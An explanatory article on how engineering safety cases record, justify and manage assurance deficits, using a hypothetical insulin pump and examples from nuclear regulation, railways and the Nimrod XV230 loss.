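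A claim marked "asCited" cannot look better supported than the claim it cites. If the battery supplier marks its claim as "needsSupport", the manufacturer's claim about the battery inherits that declaration. GSN is looser. Engineers can mark a claim to show that its support should come from another part of the safety case, under an agreement they have not yet named. A reader has to look elsewhere to find out whether that support was ever provided.

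None of the six declarations means "no method exists". An author would probably choose "needsSupport" for the claim about a billion hours, although the phrase "yet to be provided" in OMG's definition suggests that support is coming. A claim also cannot be both "assumed" and "needsSupport", so a team that assumes something for now and plans to check it later has to pick one. OMG lets users attach their own labels to any item, so a team could add "reason: no known method", but other companies' software would store the label without being able to interpret it.

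### Claims with a plan but no evidence

"Not yet supported" should mean that somebody intends to support the claim. SCSC's aspirational claims, for example, have no evidence yet, but their authors have a strategy for obtaining it. Neither the diamond nor "needsSupport" includes the strategy, so a claim with tests booked for next week looks the same as one that everybody has forgotten.

OMG's format can record part of the plan. In OMG's example, a supplier and a certifier agree that a system needs a hazard log. They enter the log as an abstract item to show that it is required but does not exist yet, and change the setting once somebody has created it. The pump's engineers could enter the missing control flow analysis report in the same way, which would give it a place in the safety case before anybody started work on it.

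The wrong plan can produce the self-fulfilling prophecy that SCSC warns about. If the engineers plan only more simulated meals, each completed meal will seem to confirm that the software always returns a dose. A control flow analysis is a better choice because it could prove them wrong. Writing down in advance which result would make them give up the claim also helps, because a bad result is much easier to explain away if nobody has defined it as bad.

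If the evidence goes against the claim, SCSC says that authors must not ignore it. They should revise the argument or the claim so that it holds despite the counter-evidence, or change the claim to reflect the new uncertainty. For example, the engineers might find a loop that waits for a sensor, add a time limit, and claim that the software either returns a dose or raises an alarm within two seconds. This revision is reasonable, but a team could keep weakening a claim until it fits the test results. A reviewer can notice this only if the earlier wording has been kept.

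### A form for each defeater

A symbol has no room for a plan, a history or a reason. Engineers can add these as extra boxes, but the diagram soon becomes hard to read. *Defeater Cards*, a June 2026 proposal from researchers at Iowa State University, moves these details to a separate form, called a card, for each defeater.

To decide what to include, the researchers reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and on documentation in neighbouring fields such as AI auditing. Two of them coded the papers independently and settled their differences. They arrived at 16 criteria in five groups:

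| Group | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Provenance (3) | How somebody found the defeater; what prompted it; the version and stage of the system |
| Auditability (2) | The contributors' expertise; a trail of their contributions and challenges |
| Justification and scope (5) | Reasons for raising, ranking or dismissing it; its premises; its severity and likelihood; the conditions in which it applies; the component it affects |
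| Mitigation (4) | The response and its limits; monitoring and triggers for another look; the remaining risk; how reliable the response is |
| Dialectic reasoning (2) | The challenges and replies; the status and decisions at each review |

The card starts with an identifier, a tag, a type, a version, a date and a status such as "open", "mitigated" or "residual". Its other fields come under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how, followed by a space for comments. The "how" section has room for limitations, where an author could explain that no method exists. The researchers accept that limits on what people can know sometimes make a defeater impossible to resolve, and they ask for monitoring in those cases.

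The evaluation consists of two worked cards, one for a drone and one for a circuit made of DNA, and a public collection of twelve more from seven systems. The drone card covers a system that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The argument relied on the sensors as backups for each other, but according to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors. This is more useful than defeaters that amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work", which the researchers criticise in the literature.

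The same card also shows that an author can fill in every section and still confuse a reviewer. The description lists blocked views and radar clutter as causes, but the response only stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. One field reports late evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights, another gives a frequency of 15% in 100 test missions, and the card doesn't explain how the figures relate. The paper's text links the defeater to claim G1.2, but the card names claim C3.2. This mismatch weakens traceability, which the cards are supposed to improve.

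It is unknown whether the cards help other people. The researchers say the form led users to write cards that reviewers could understand, but they report no measurements and leave user studies for later. They also admit that authors can still game the process by leaving out serious defeaters.

The card has two further weaknesses as a record of assurance deficits. Engineers have to phrase the gap as an objection, as in GSN, and there is no field for who must resolve it or by when. The "who" section covers only the people and tools that contributed to the analysis. To protect privacy, the researchers advise recording people's professional backgrounds rather than their names, which still helps a reviewer judge whether the contributors were qualified.

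### A record for the missing control flow analysis

A complete record can combine parts of these approaches and add an owner. The record below covers the missing control flow analysis, an example from Hawkins and colleagues. Entries marked "published" take their substance from Hawkins and colleagues, those marked "adapted" combine their general point with invented pump details, and those marked "invented" are entirely illustrative.

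| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim affected | The dosing software always returns a dose. | Adapted |
| Gap | There is no control flow analysis to show that the code is free of infinite loops. | Published |
| Possible counter-evidence | The analysis might reveal an infinite loop. One loop waits for a pressure reading and has no time limit. | Adapted |
| Effect | The pump could stop delivering insulin without raising an alarm. The claim about hyperglycaemia would lose part of its support. | Invented |
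| Owner | The lead software engineer, who must report by 30 November. | Invented |
| Treatment | Carry out the analysis. Add a hardware timer that sounds an alarm if the software stops responding. | Adapted |
| Acceptance | Not accepted. The safety manager will decide after the analysis, considering how likely a remaining loop is and how much the rest of the argument depends on the claim. | Adapted |
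| Review trigger | Any change to the dosing code or the compiler, or any report of a frozen pump. | Invented |

The fields and the entries come from different sources. Hawkins and colleagues discuss the claim, the gap, the possible counter-evidence, its effect on the argument, the treatment and the grounds for acceptance, but do not set them out as a form. The review trigger corresponds to a criterion in *Defeater Cards*. The owner field is an addition.

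Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to treat a deficit: change the design, change how people operate the system, change the safety argument, or produce more evidence for the confidence argument. The record uses two of them. The analysis would produce evidence, and the timer would change the design so that the patient gets a warning if the program freezes. Fitting the timer would not close the gap, because the timer does not show that the software always returns a dose. It would change the effect of the gap, so the owner would have to update that entry. The timer also needs its own tests, and until the engineers have run them, it has a gap that belongs in a separate record.

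The analyst can start from the counter-evidence entry. If the pressure sensor can fail without sending a reading, the loop is a defect that the engineers have to fix. If other hardware guarantees a reading, they can say so in the record and move on to the rest of the code. They should keep the record even if the analysis finds nothing, because the result applies only to the version they analysed. Without a review trigger, the safety case could still cite the old result after a programmer adds a new loop.

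The reason for the gap can also change. Suppose the engineers discover that part of the dosing software came from a supplier that has gone out of business, and they have neither the source code nor a tool that can analyse the compiled program. The claim and the gap would read much as before, and in GSN the claim would look exactly the same. But the deadline of 30 November would be pointless. The engineers would have to write "no method available" in the record and change the treatment, perhaps by replacing the supplier's code with software they can analyse.

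## When may a known gap be accepted?

The safety manager still has to decide whether the missing control flow analysis is acceptable, and to record a reason that a regulator could check. Hawkins and colleagues set out what this reason should contain, and Menon and colleagues explain how to weigh the cost of closing a gap against the effect of leaving it open. The two approaches are mostly compatible, although cost plays a much smaller part in the first.

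### What a confidence argument has to establish

Suppose the engineers cite the report on the dose tests under the claim that the pump never exceeds its maximum dose. By drawing that arrow, they assert that the report supports the claim. Hawkins and colleagues provide a pattern for the confidence argument that belongs to the arrow. The engineers have to persuade a sceptical reader of three things:

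1. There is credible support for the assertion.
2. The engineers have identified its assurance deficits.
3. The deficits that remain are acceptable.

The support in step 1 usually concerns how people did the work, such as the test plan, the tools and the system that tracks software versions. Hawkins and colleagues keep such claims out of the safety argument, where every claim has to be about the pump itself, because mixing the two makes arguments long and hard to follow. The engineers can stop adding support when "no reasonable observer would deny" that their evidence counts in the assertion's favour. This standard is fairly easy to meet because even weak evidence can count in an assertion's favour, so most of the difficulty is in the other two steps.

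For step 2, the engineers have to show that they searched properly. SCSC suggests that they can apply a full set of guidewords to every part of the argument and stop when they reach the end. But they then have to defend their choice of guidewords.

In step 3, the engineers consider each remaining deficit and can accept it on either of two grounds. One is that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, so closing the gap would probably reveal nothing wrong. The other is that the safety argument is not very sensitive to the gap, because other arguments and evidence would support the conclusion even if something were wrong.

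Hawkins and colleagues' diagram of the pattern requires the engineers to show at least one of the two grounds, but their text requires both. In the control flow analysis, the engineers may think that an infinite loop is unlikely, but if nothing else in the pump would detect a frozen program, a loop could kill somebody. Under the diagram's rule, they could accept the gap without mentioning that danger. The opposite case is less worrying, because a well-tested timer that catches every freeze would make even a likely loop fairly harmless. The pattern should probably be read as requiring engineers to consider both grounds always, and to rely on one only when it is strong enough to make up for the other.

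The engineers go through the three steps twice for a piece of evidence, once for its trustworthiness and once for its appropriateness. They can do the same for context, such as the hazard list. SCSC points out that a confidence argument for the list removes the need to assume it is complete and correct. A reviewer can then see the reasons for trusting the list, but the engineers also have to defend any gaps in their search for hazards.

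### Four treatments for one gap

Engineers must treat a deficit they cannot accept as it stands. Hawkins and colleagues list four treatments, which are easiest to compare when applied to a single gap, such as the lack of simulated meals from children.

| Treatment | Example from Hawkins and colleagues | For the children (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Add a hardware backup when it is impractical to show that the software is good enough | Fit a mechanical limit on the insulin delivered per hour |
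| Restrict operation | Limit the conditions of use | Sell the pump only to adults |
| Change the safety argument | Add an independent source of evidence | Cite hospital records of children who used an earlier pump with the same software |
| Obtain more evidence for the confidence argument | Increase the coverage of the software tests | Simulate several hundred children's meals |

The hospital records and the extra simulations would reduce the engineers' ignorance, while the mechanical limit, like the hardware timer in the control flow record, would only make that ignorance matter less. Selling only to adults narrows the claim to exclude the gap, but it creates a new one, because the manufacturer doesn't know how many doctors will prescribe the pump for teenagers anyway.

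A team could reasonably classify a new test report as either a change to the argument or more evidence. It matters more whether the new evidence is independent of the old. The hospital records do not depend on the simulator, so they would still be useful if it turned out to be wrong, while several hundred more simulated meals would not be.

Hawkins and colleagues describe treatment as taking one of the four actions, while SCSC allows one or more. Combining actions is often the practical choice. For example, the manufacturer could sell the pump only to adults for the first year, run the children's simulations in the meantime, and lift the restriction if the results are good.

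Hawkins and colleagues observe that engineers could often keep generating evidence indefinitely and gain a little more confidence each time, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

### As confident as reasonably practicable

The UK Ministry of Defence expects a safety case to document that all identified risks are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Roughly, a risk that is neither negligible nor intolerable may remain if reducing it further would cost far more than the reduction is worth. Menon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to confidence and call the result ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable". Under ACARP, engineers may leave an assurance deficit open if it is neither negligible nor intolerable and the cost of closing it is out of proportion to the effect of leaving it.

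They estimate that effect in two stages, beginning with the importance of the claim. Menon and colleagues use the example of a voter, a component that compares the outputs of several redundant channels and selects one. A fault in one channel may do no harm because the voter can reject its output, but a fault in the voter could make the whole arrangement fail. Claims about the voter therefore need more assurance than claims about any one channel. If the project has already set safety integrity requirements, which reflect how much depends on each safety function, the engineers can use them to judge importance.

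The engineers then estimate how much the deficit reduces confidence in that claim. If they tested the wrong version of the dosing software, the claim about the maximum dose loses most of its support. If they tested the right version but skipped one rare combination of settings, it loses very little. A large gap in an unimportant claim may matter less than a small gap in an important one.

Menon and colleagues sort the results into three classes. The pump examples are invented.

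| Class | Effect of leaving the gap open | What the engineers have to do | Pump example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Too great to justify under any circumstances | Reduce the effect, whatever it costs | The dose tests used a different version of the software |
| Tolerable | More than negligible, but not necessarily intolerable | Close the gap unless the cost is out of proportion | Nobody has done a control flow analysis |
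| Broadly acceptable | Negligible | Explain why the gap may remain | The word processor may have altered the layout of the design document |

A gap's class depends on the system as well as the gap itself. A missing control flow analysis might be intolerable for dosing software with no other safeguard, but broadly acceptable for software that adjusts screen brightness. Menon and colleagues therefore say that engineers must judge each deficit within a specific argument and cannot declare a standard argument sufficient for every project.

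They also want an explicit justification in all cases, even when the effect is negligible. Accepting a gap usually changes nothing in the pump, so the written reason may be the only sign that anybody thought about it. SCSC similarly says that review records are especially important when somebody rejected a comment and left the safety case unchanged. Without the reason, the next reviewer is likely to raise the same doubt.

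The classes have no numerical boundaries, so two teams could put the same gap into different classes. Menon and colleagues advise engineers to ask an expert if they cannot choose a class, but this helps only if the expert knows something the team does not. The two-stage estimate is particularly hard to make for the hazard list. The claim is obviously important, but nobody can say how much confidence to subtract for a missing hazard without some idea of what it might be.

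Unlike the confidence argument pattern, ACARP makes the acceptance of a gap depend partly on the effort needed to close it. Hawkins and colleagues write that the effort spent on a deficit should reflect its risk, but their diagram contains no claim about effort. An engineer who filled it in could accept a gap because counter-evidence seemed unlikely, even if an afternoon's work would have settled the question. ACARP would require that work if the gap was more than negligible.

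### The pump's design document

Hawkins and colleagues apply the pattern to the deficits in the pump's design document. One deficit is that the word processor might have corrupted the file. They argue that counter-evidence is unlikely because nobody has reported this fault in the program. They also argue that the safety argument is not very sensitive to this gap, because engineers test and analyse the finished pump and would notice if it did not match the document.

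The point about testing is the stronger of the two, but it relies on the tests being independent of the document. Suppose the file has lost a decimal point and gives the maximum dose as 25 units instead of 2.5. If the programmers worked from an earlier, correct copy, the testers will find that the pump will not deliver doses that the document allows. If the programmers and the testers both used the corrupted file, the pump will deliver 25 units and pass the test.

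Hawkins and colleagues list the risk of a wrong version but don't work through it. In its 2021 version of the example, SCSC addresses this risk with evidence of effective configuration control, the procedure for tracking which version is current. SCSC also adds another deficit, the relative inexperience of the engineer who wrote the design document, and addresses it with an independent review. After the review, the manufacturer accepts a smaller gap, the chance that the reviewers missed the engineer's mistakes.

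Hawkins and colleagues again give both grounds for accepting the gap about alterations by patients, which would make the document wrong. They argue that counter-evidence is unlikely because patients are "generally considered responsible" and there are no reports of tampering. They also argue that sensitivity is low because the pump checks its own operation for consistency and reasonableness, which would very probably detect tampering and raise an alarm. SCSC kept both grounds ten years later.

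### What "no reports of tampering" can show

A lack of reports is good evidence only if tampering would probably have led to reports. The manufacturer receives a report only if somebody notices the alteration or its effects, recognises the alteration as the cause, and decides to report it. A patient who has altered her own pump may prefer to keep quiet. If her blood sugar falls too low, her doctor may blame a missed meal.

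SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, warns of the same problem in guidance on using the operational history of software. People using manual reporting schemes under-report and misdiagnose failures, especially when a failure is transient or somebody repairs the system in the field. Both could easily happen with the pump, since a patient can undo an alteration before anybody else sees it.

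If the manufacturer has received no reports of altered pumps, it cannot interpret their absence without knowing how often people report alterations. Suppose 10,000 patients use the pump and 50 of them have altered it. If each alteration has a 1% chance of reaching the manufacturer, there is about a 60% chance that the manufacturer hears of none. If each has a 50% chance, hearing of none is almost impossible. Hawkins and colleagues do not say how many patients had used the pumps, for how long, or whether anyone had asked them.

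The claim that patients are responsible adds little support. A responsible patient might alter her pump because she monitors her blood sugar carefully and believes she can improve on the standard settings. Responsible patients are less likely to tamper maliciously or carelessly, but if one did alter her pump, the design document would be wrong whatever her motive.

The case for accepting this deficit therefore rests mostly on the built-in checks. These are a better basis because engineers can test them, for example by altering twenty pumps in different ways and counting the alarms. But the checks are part of the pump, and a patient who is tired of alarms might disable them, so the engineers would need to include that alteration in the test. The claim that the checks detect tampering "with a high probability" also needs its own evidence.

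The manufacturer could also improve the evidence from the field. SaRS suggests that a system's built-in tests may provide more accurate failure data than manual reports. If the pump logged every failed check, and technicians copied the logs during routine servicing, the manufacturer could claim that 2,000 pumps had recorded no failed checks in a year. The logs would still miss any alteration that the checks cannot detect, but a reviewer would know how many pumps the claim covered and how they had been checked. Adding a log to a pump that already performs the checks would probably cost little, so it would be hard to justify under ACARP relying on a lack of reports instead.

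The pump in the example is hypothetical, and SCSC says it simplified its version for clarity, so it would be unfair to judge the example as a real safety case. But authors copy examples, and they could easily copy "no reports" into a safety case for a product that hardly anybody has used.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Menon and colleagues describe closing a deficit as "buying" information, which suggests comparing the cost of closing it with the value of the information. The table makes this comparison for two gaps in the pump's safety case, using invented numbers.

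| | Control flow analysis of the dosing software | Manual check of the design document for corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem exists | 4% | 0.01% |
| Chance that nothing else would catch it | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that this work would find it | 90% | 90% |
| Loss if the pump goes on sale with the problem | £5 million | £5 million |
| Expected loss avoided | £90,000 | £45 |
| Cost of the work | £40,000 | £10,000 |

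The expected loss avoided is the product of the four figures above it. The manufacturer should pay for the control flow analysis, which costs less than half what it is expected to save. The manual check costs over 200 times what it is expected to save, so the manufacturer can leave that gap open and record why.

Of the two grounds in the pattern, the likelihood of counter-evidence corresponds to the chance that the problem exists, and the sensitivity of the argument corresponds to the chance that nothing else would catch it. These chances multiply, so the engineers cannot tell whether one is low enough without some idea of the other.

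The calculation is most useful when the cost and the expected saving are far apart. Even if a corrupted document is ten times as likely as the engineers estimated, the manual check still costs over twenty times what it saves. The decision about the control flow analysis depends more on the estimate. If the chance of a loop is 0.4% instead of 4%, the expected saving falls to £9,000, and the work costs more than four times that. Menon and colleagues do not say whether four times is out of proportion. The engineers also have little basis for choosing between 4% and 0.4%, since their ignorance about loops is the reason for the calculation.

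Menon and colleagues accept that a formal analysis like this is possible in theory, but think a qualitative comparison will often be more useful. That seems right for the control flow analysis, where a percentage might make a guess look more reliable than it is.

### Evidence that does not reduce the risk

On the invented figures, the control flow analysis has a more than 96% chance of finding nothing. The manufacturer would then have spent £40,000 without making the pump any safer. A safety manager might reasonably object that the money could have been spent on reducing the pump's dangers.

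Menon and colleagues agree that the two are different, since ALARP concerns measures that directly reduce risk and ACARP concerns measures that increase confidence. They argue that confidence is worth paying for because somebody has to decide whether to rely on the pump, and closing the gap may reveal counter-evidence while there is still time to act on it. The risk falls only if the engineers find a problem and fix it, and the £90,000 in the table comes entirely from those cases.

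Gathering evidence can also save money when it reveals no problem. Menon and colleagues count extra safeguards elsewhere in the system as part of the cost of leaving a gap open. Suppose the manufacturer expects to sell 20,000 pumps and would have to fit each one with a £3 hardware timer if the gap stayed open. An analysis that found no problem might then save £60,000, provided the timer had no other purpose.

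This reply works well when the evidence and the safeguard address the same gap, because the engineers can compare them as alternatives. It works less well across the whole pump, where the same £40,000 might pay for a better needle that prevents infections, a hazard unrelated to the control flow analysis. Engineers who apply ALARP to hazards and ACARP to deficits end up with two lists of worthwhile work and need some other way to divide one budget between them.

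### One gap behind several arguments

Engineers often accept a gap because other evidence makes up for it. This is legitimate, but it fails if that evidence has the same gap. The table shows how a safety case for the pump could go wrong. The entries about errors in the design document and alterations by patients are based on Hawkins and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Gap | Reason for accepting it |
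|---|---|
| The design document may contain errors | Tests of the finished pump would reveal them |
| The testers may have expected the wrong results | They took the expected results from the design document |
| Patients may alter the pump | The built-in checks would raise an alarm |
| The built-in checks may miss some alterations | The design document describes what each check covers |

Each reason sounds plausible by itself, but together they show that the manufacturer trusts the document because of the tests and the tests because of the document. The built-in checks also depend on the document, so one corrupted file could undermine all four entries.

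Hawkins and colleagues want the writers of a safety argument to combine the separate pieces of their confidence argument into one overall argument and check it for shared deficits. In that overall argument, they also have to justify any claim that a strength in one place makes up for a shortfall in another. SCSC repeats the advice in nearly the same words.

Neither explains in detail how to carry out that check. One way would be to draw up a table like the one above for the whole safety case and trace each reason back to evidence that does not depend on another accepted gap. If the reasons depend on each other in a circle, the engineers need information from outside it. For example, the testers could take the maximum dose from medical guidance on insulin instead of from the design document.

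### Small gaps that add up

Unrelated gaps can also be acceptable individually but unacceptable together. Suppose a safety case has forty accepted deficits, each with a 1% chance of hiding a serious problem. If the chances are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one deficit hides a serious problem. A manager who approved them one at a time might not expect the combined risk to be so high.

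Whether engineers record a gap as one deficit or several can also change the decision. Suppose the manufacturer has not tested the alarm on ten kinds of partial blockage, a test rig would cost £30,000, and testing each kind would avoid an expected loss of £4,000 (again an invented figure). The rig costs more than seven times what it saves on any one kind, so an engineer who recorded ten separate deficits could accept them all. But one rig can test all ten kinds and avoid an expected loss of £40,000, so an engineer who recorded a single deficit called "partial blockages" would buy it. This can happen without bad faith, but a team could also split the deficit deliberately to avoid buying the rig.

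Hawkins and colleagues recognise that overall confidence, like overall risk, is more than a collection of separate judgements. Menon and colleagues partly account for this by judging each deficit's effect on the safety of the whole system, but they still classify deficits one at a time. Neither paper gives a rule for combining them. Reviewers can at least group related deficits and ask how they would classify the group if it were a single gap.

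Large safety cases make this harder because only some assertions get a confidence argument. SCSC advises engineers to choose assertions that are critical or unusual, or in which confidence is hard to demonstrate. Engineers may never list the deficits behind the other assertions. A reviewer who adds up the accepted gaps will then miss these deficits, and they will stay in the safety case even though nobody decided to accept them.

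## What happens to a gap that cannot be justified?

The engineers may find a gap in the insulin pump's safety case that they can neither close nor accept. The dosing code from the supplier that went out of business could create such a gap, because nobody can analyse it. Somebody then has to decide whether the project may continue, and on what terms. The University of York's *Interim Standard of Best Practice on Software* (2009), the guidance for UK defence software, includes a procedure for this decision.

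### Four outcomes

In their summary of the procedure, Menon and colleagues divide a project into four phases. In the initial phase, the customer chooses a supplier and agrees a contract. In the development phase, the supplier writes the software and builds the safety argument, and managers periodically decide whether the argument is acceptable. In the acceptance phase, the customer assesses the finished software. The fourth phase, containment, is for projects with a significant problem that the planned work cannot fix.

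Managers choose from the same four outcomes in development and in containment, but the outcomes have different meanings.

| Outcome | In development | In containment |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Every deficit has a justification | Not available |
| Proceed with specified safety work | A deficit lacks a justification, but the developers know how they will provide one | Add new safety work to the plan, or compensate for the gap elsewhere in the system |
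| Repeat steps | The developers can address the deficit only by changing or redoing part of their work on the argument | Halt further development until different checks have reduced the deficit |
| Terminate | Nobody has a strategy for reducing the deficit enough, so the project enters containment | Nobody has a strategy for reducing the deficit, so managers consider changing how and where the software will be used |

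Suppose the pump's engineers have not yet done the control flow analysis, but they have the source code and have booked a specialist. The managers can let the project proceed on condition that the specialist does the analysis. If the engineers ran the dose tests on the wrong version of the software, they have to repeat the tests. But nobody has a plan for the supplier's unreadable code, so the project goes into containment.

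Technical experts can tell the managers whether the evidence is good enough, but Menon and colleagues treat the final decision as the managers' responsibility. The project has to record who took part in the decision and keep the documents it was based on. Even if the software is finished, the project can reach the acceptance phase only if managers judge the safety argument acceptable.

### Containment and the deficit report

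A project can enter containment in two ways. The people who write the safety argument may realise that they cannot justify every deficit and that future work is unlikely to help, in which case the project enters containment without waiting for the next review of the argument. Managers may also notice significant problems in how the project manages safety or in the safety case itself, even in its final version. This second route is an important backup because developers who have worked on an argument for two years may keep hoping that the next test will resolve the deficits.

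The developers then have to give the managers the safety argument, its evidence and two reports. One report assesses the deficit's local effects and its effects on the whole system. For the unreadable code, the local effect is that the software might fail to return a dose, and the effect on the system is that the pump might stop without an alarm.

Menon and colleagues ask for these effects only "where known". This is realistic, but the report may be shortest when the gap is most serious, because engineers who cannot read a program may also be unable to say what would happen if it went wrong.

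The other report should identify any techniques for addressing the deficit, explain how each would fit into the project's safety plan, and compare how much assurance they would add. The pump's engineers might compare writing new dosing software, which they could analyse in full, with fitting the hardware timer, which would be quicker but would not close the gap. Neither report has to name an owner or a deadline for the remaining work, although the safety plan could include both.

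If the managers can add a task that might close the gap, they put it in the plan and development continues. When the project's constraints make that infeasible, development may still continue if someone finds a way to manage the risk at the level of the whole system, as with the timer. Menon and colleagues require this choice to have the cooperation of outside developers and approval across the entire system. That makes sense, because the software team would be asking other people to make up for its lack of evidence. The hardware team might object that the pump has no room for a timer.

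Sometimes development should stop until different checks have reduced the deficit. The reason Menon and colleagues give is that work done in the meantime could be wasted. For example, if the engineers have to replace the dosing software, they may also lose anything they have built on top of it.

### When does a project end?

Menon and colleagues define termination in their general list of outcomes as ending the project's development, but their table shows that it is less final in practice. A project that "terminates" during development enters containment, and one that "terminates" during containment moves to a discussion of whether the software could be used differently. For example, the manufacturer might propose selling the pump only to hospitals, where nurses would measure each patient's blood sugar every hour and notice if the insulin had stopped.

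An assurance deficit does not automatically end a project. Menon and colleagues designed their guidance so that managers evaluate every reasonable way of proceeding before they give up. Presumably, the project ends if no remedy works and no narrower use of the system would make the gap acceptable.

The advantage is that a project doesn't collapse because one team cannot solve its problem alone. The drawback is that managers decide to stop only after many opportunities to continue, each of which costs money they will not want to write off. They also have to judge whether a proposed remedy is realistic. A team that always has another idea could stay in containment for a long time, and the summary sets no limit on how often it may try.

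### Open findings in nuclear regulation

A regulator can set firmer limits because it controls what a company may do next. In Great Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can assess a new reactor design before anyone has permission to build it at a particular site. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) describes three steps, which normally take about four years in total. The company requesting the assessment is usually the reactor's vendor. ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation if it is confident that a company could build and operate the design safely and securely.

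ONR sorts the problems that remain at the end according to their seriousness and who can solve them.

| What remains | ONR's judgement | Who has to act | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment Finding | The general case is sufficient but will need further evidence | The company licensed to run the site | During detailed design, procurement, construction or commissioning |
| GDA issue | The problem is significant but resolvable | The vendor | Before ONR will consider allowing safety-related construction |
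| Unacceptable shortfall | ONR cannot confirm the design | The vendor, if it wants to try again | No deadline |

When GDA issues remain, ONR can issue an interim confirmation only if the vendor has a credible plan and timetable for resolving each one. York's procedure also lets a project continue based on a plan. The difference is that ONR specifies what the company cannot do until it has carried out the plan, and enforces those limits itself. ONR expects GDA issues to be the exception.

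An Assessment Finding usually concerns evidence that nobody could have at this stage. It may depend on the site, the operator's choices, or tests that require a partly built reactor. The label is more informative than an undeveloped claim in GSN because a reader learns who will have to provide the evidence and roughly when it could exist.

One example comes from the UK HPR1000, a reactor design that went through the process between 2017 and 2022. The environment agencies assess environmental protection alongside ONR's work on safety and security. *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design*, from the environmental assessment, explains that the vendor could not fully develop some environmental controls without knowing the site. Assessment Finding 1 therefore requires the future site operator to "develop arrangements for managing GDA commitments, Assessment Findings, requirements and assumptions"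 about environmental protection.

To close it, an operator would have to set up these arrangements during site licensing. The record explains the gap and assigns the work to "the future site operator", but there is no such operator until a company decides to build the reactor. Until then, the finding can stay open without anybody having neglected it. This is reasonable for a reactor that does not exist, but it would be a poor model for a product already on sale, where the risk would begin before anyone was responsible for closing the gap.

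Delay can also make a gap harder to close. ONR warns that if a vendor pauses after an interim confirmation, the design or the standards may change in the meantime, and ONR may have to reassess parts it had already accepted. Its confirmations expire after ten years, which prevents an old judgement from remaining in force without review. A vendor that wants to renew one has to review its safety case and may have to improve the design.

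The confirmation is not legally binding, and a company can apply for a site licence without one. ONR's power comes later, when a licensed company needs specific permission to start any construction that affects nuclear safety.

### Conditions that pass to a railway operator

Railway suppliers pass some unresolved gaps to the operator as application conditions, which are restrictions or duties that the operator must observe for the supplier's safety case to hold. For example, the supplier of a signalling unit might have no evidence about how its relays age after five years, so it requires the operator to replace them within that time. The condition closes the gap in the safety case, but passengers are protected only if the maintenance staff know about it and replace the relays.

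An ONR inspector can refuse permission for the next stage of construction if a finding is still open. An application condition may have to be met every day for decades, so somebody has to keep checking it. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls evidence from the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that suggests how such checks can fail. A former railway inspector said that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what people were doing on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Such auditors could confirm that the condition about relays was in the maintenance manual without opening any signalling units.

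### Relaxing restrictions as evidence arrives

Some gaps can be closed only by using the system. This is common with autonomous vehicles and robots, which meet more situations than engineers can reproduce in tests. The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* recommends starting with extra restrictions that keep the risk acceptable despite the gap. As the operator learns more, it may be able to reduce or remove the restrictions. York calls this incremental assurance. It has promised further guidance, but the page does not yet explain how an operator should decide which restriction to lift.

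A hypothetical delivery robot shows why that decision is difficult. Its engineers don't know how reliably it detects children who run out from between parked cars. They allow it to operate only in daylight and at walking pace, with an attendant who can stop it, and after six months it has hit nobody.

The robot may have hit nobody because the attendant stopped it forty times. To decide whether it can operate alone, the engineers need to know how often the attendant intervened and what would have happened otherwise. They could learn little about how the robot's cameras perform at night from even a perfect record in daylight. The evidence also doesn't transfer easily to higher speeds, because braking distance roughly quadruples when speed doubles.

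Each restriction therefore needs its own test. The engineers might remove the attendant after 5,000 hours in which no intervention was needed, but keep the restriction to daylight until they have run separate trials at night. They should also decide in advance which results would make them tighten a restriction, because otherwise the period of restricted use only delays wider use without testing whether it is justified.

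A temporary acceptance can become permanent if nobody runs these tests. The restrictions cost money, so the operator has a reason to relax them, and every uneventful month seems to justify relaxing them. If a company accepts a risk only until it replaces a machine, each delay to the replacement also extends the acceptance, usually without anybody reconsidering the risk.

Both problems occurred with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. According to Haddon-Cave, fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s alarmed nobody, an example of what he calls the "normalization of deviance". People had come to regard a departure from the proper standard as normal because it had not yet caused a disaster. The aircraft's retirement was also postponed repeatedly, while its age made maintenance harder.

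### Hazard H73

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The crew could not reach that part of the fuselage, which had no automatic fire suppression. Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the design flaws to work done on the aircraft in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

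The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to find such flaws. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The project ran from 2001 to 2005, before the fire.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's executive summary, reports that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These figures overlap because some hazards had both labels, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct.

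Somebody had therefore noticed the danger and given it a number. The engineers had both a hazard and an assurance deficit, because nobody had properly assessed the risk of fire. Haddon-Cave's remark that the safety case "missed the key dangers" is a fair judgement of the analysis, but the list of hazards did include this one.

The review found that BAE Systems gave the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task properly and that the others could sign it off. It also found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. For many of these hazards, the company's reports contained only a vague recommendation for further work.

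The customer could have found this out by reading those reports. The review found that the Ministry's team had not read them carefully and had left a relatively junior person to manage the project without enough supervision. QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave adds that the handover was a PowerPoint session.

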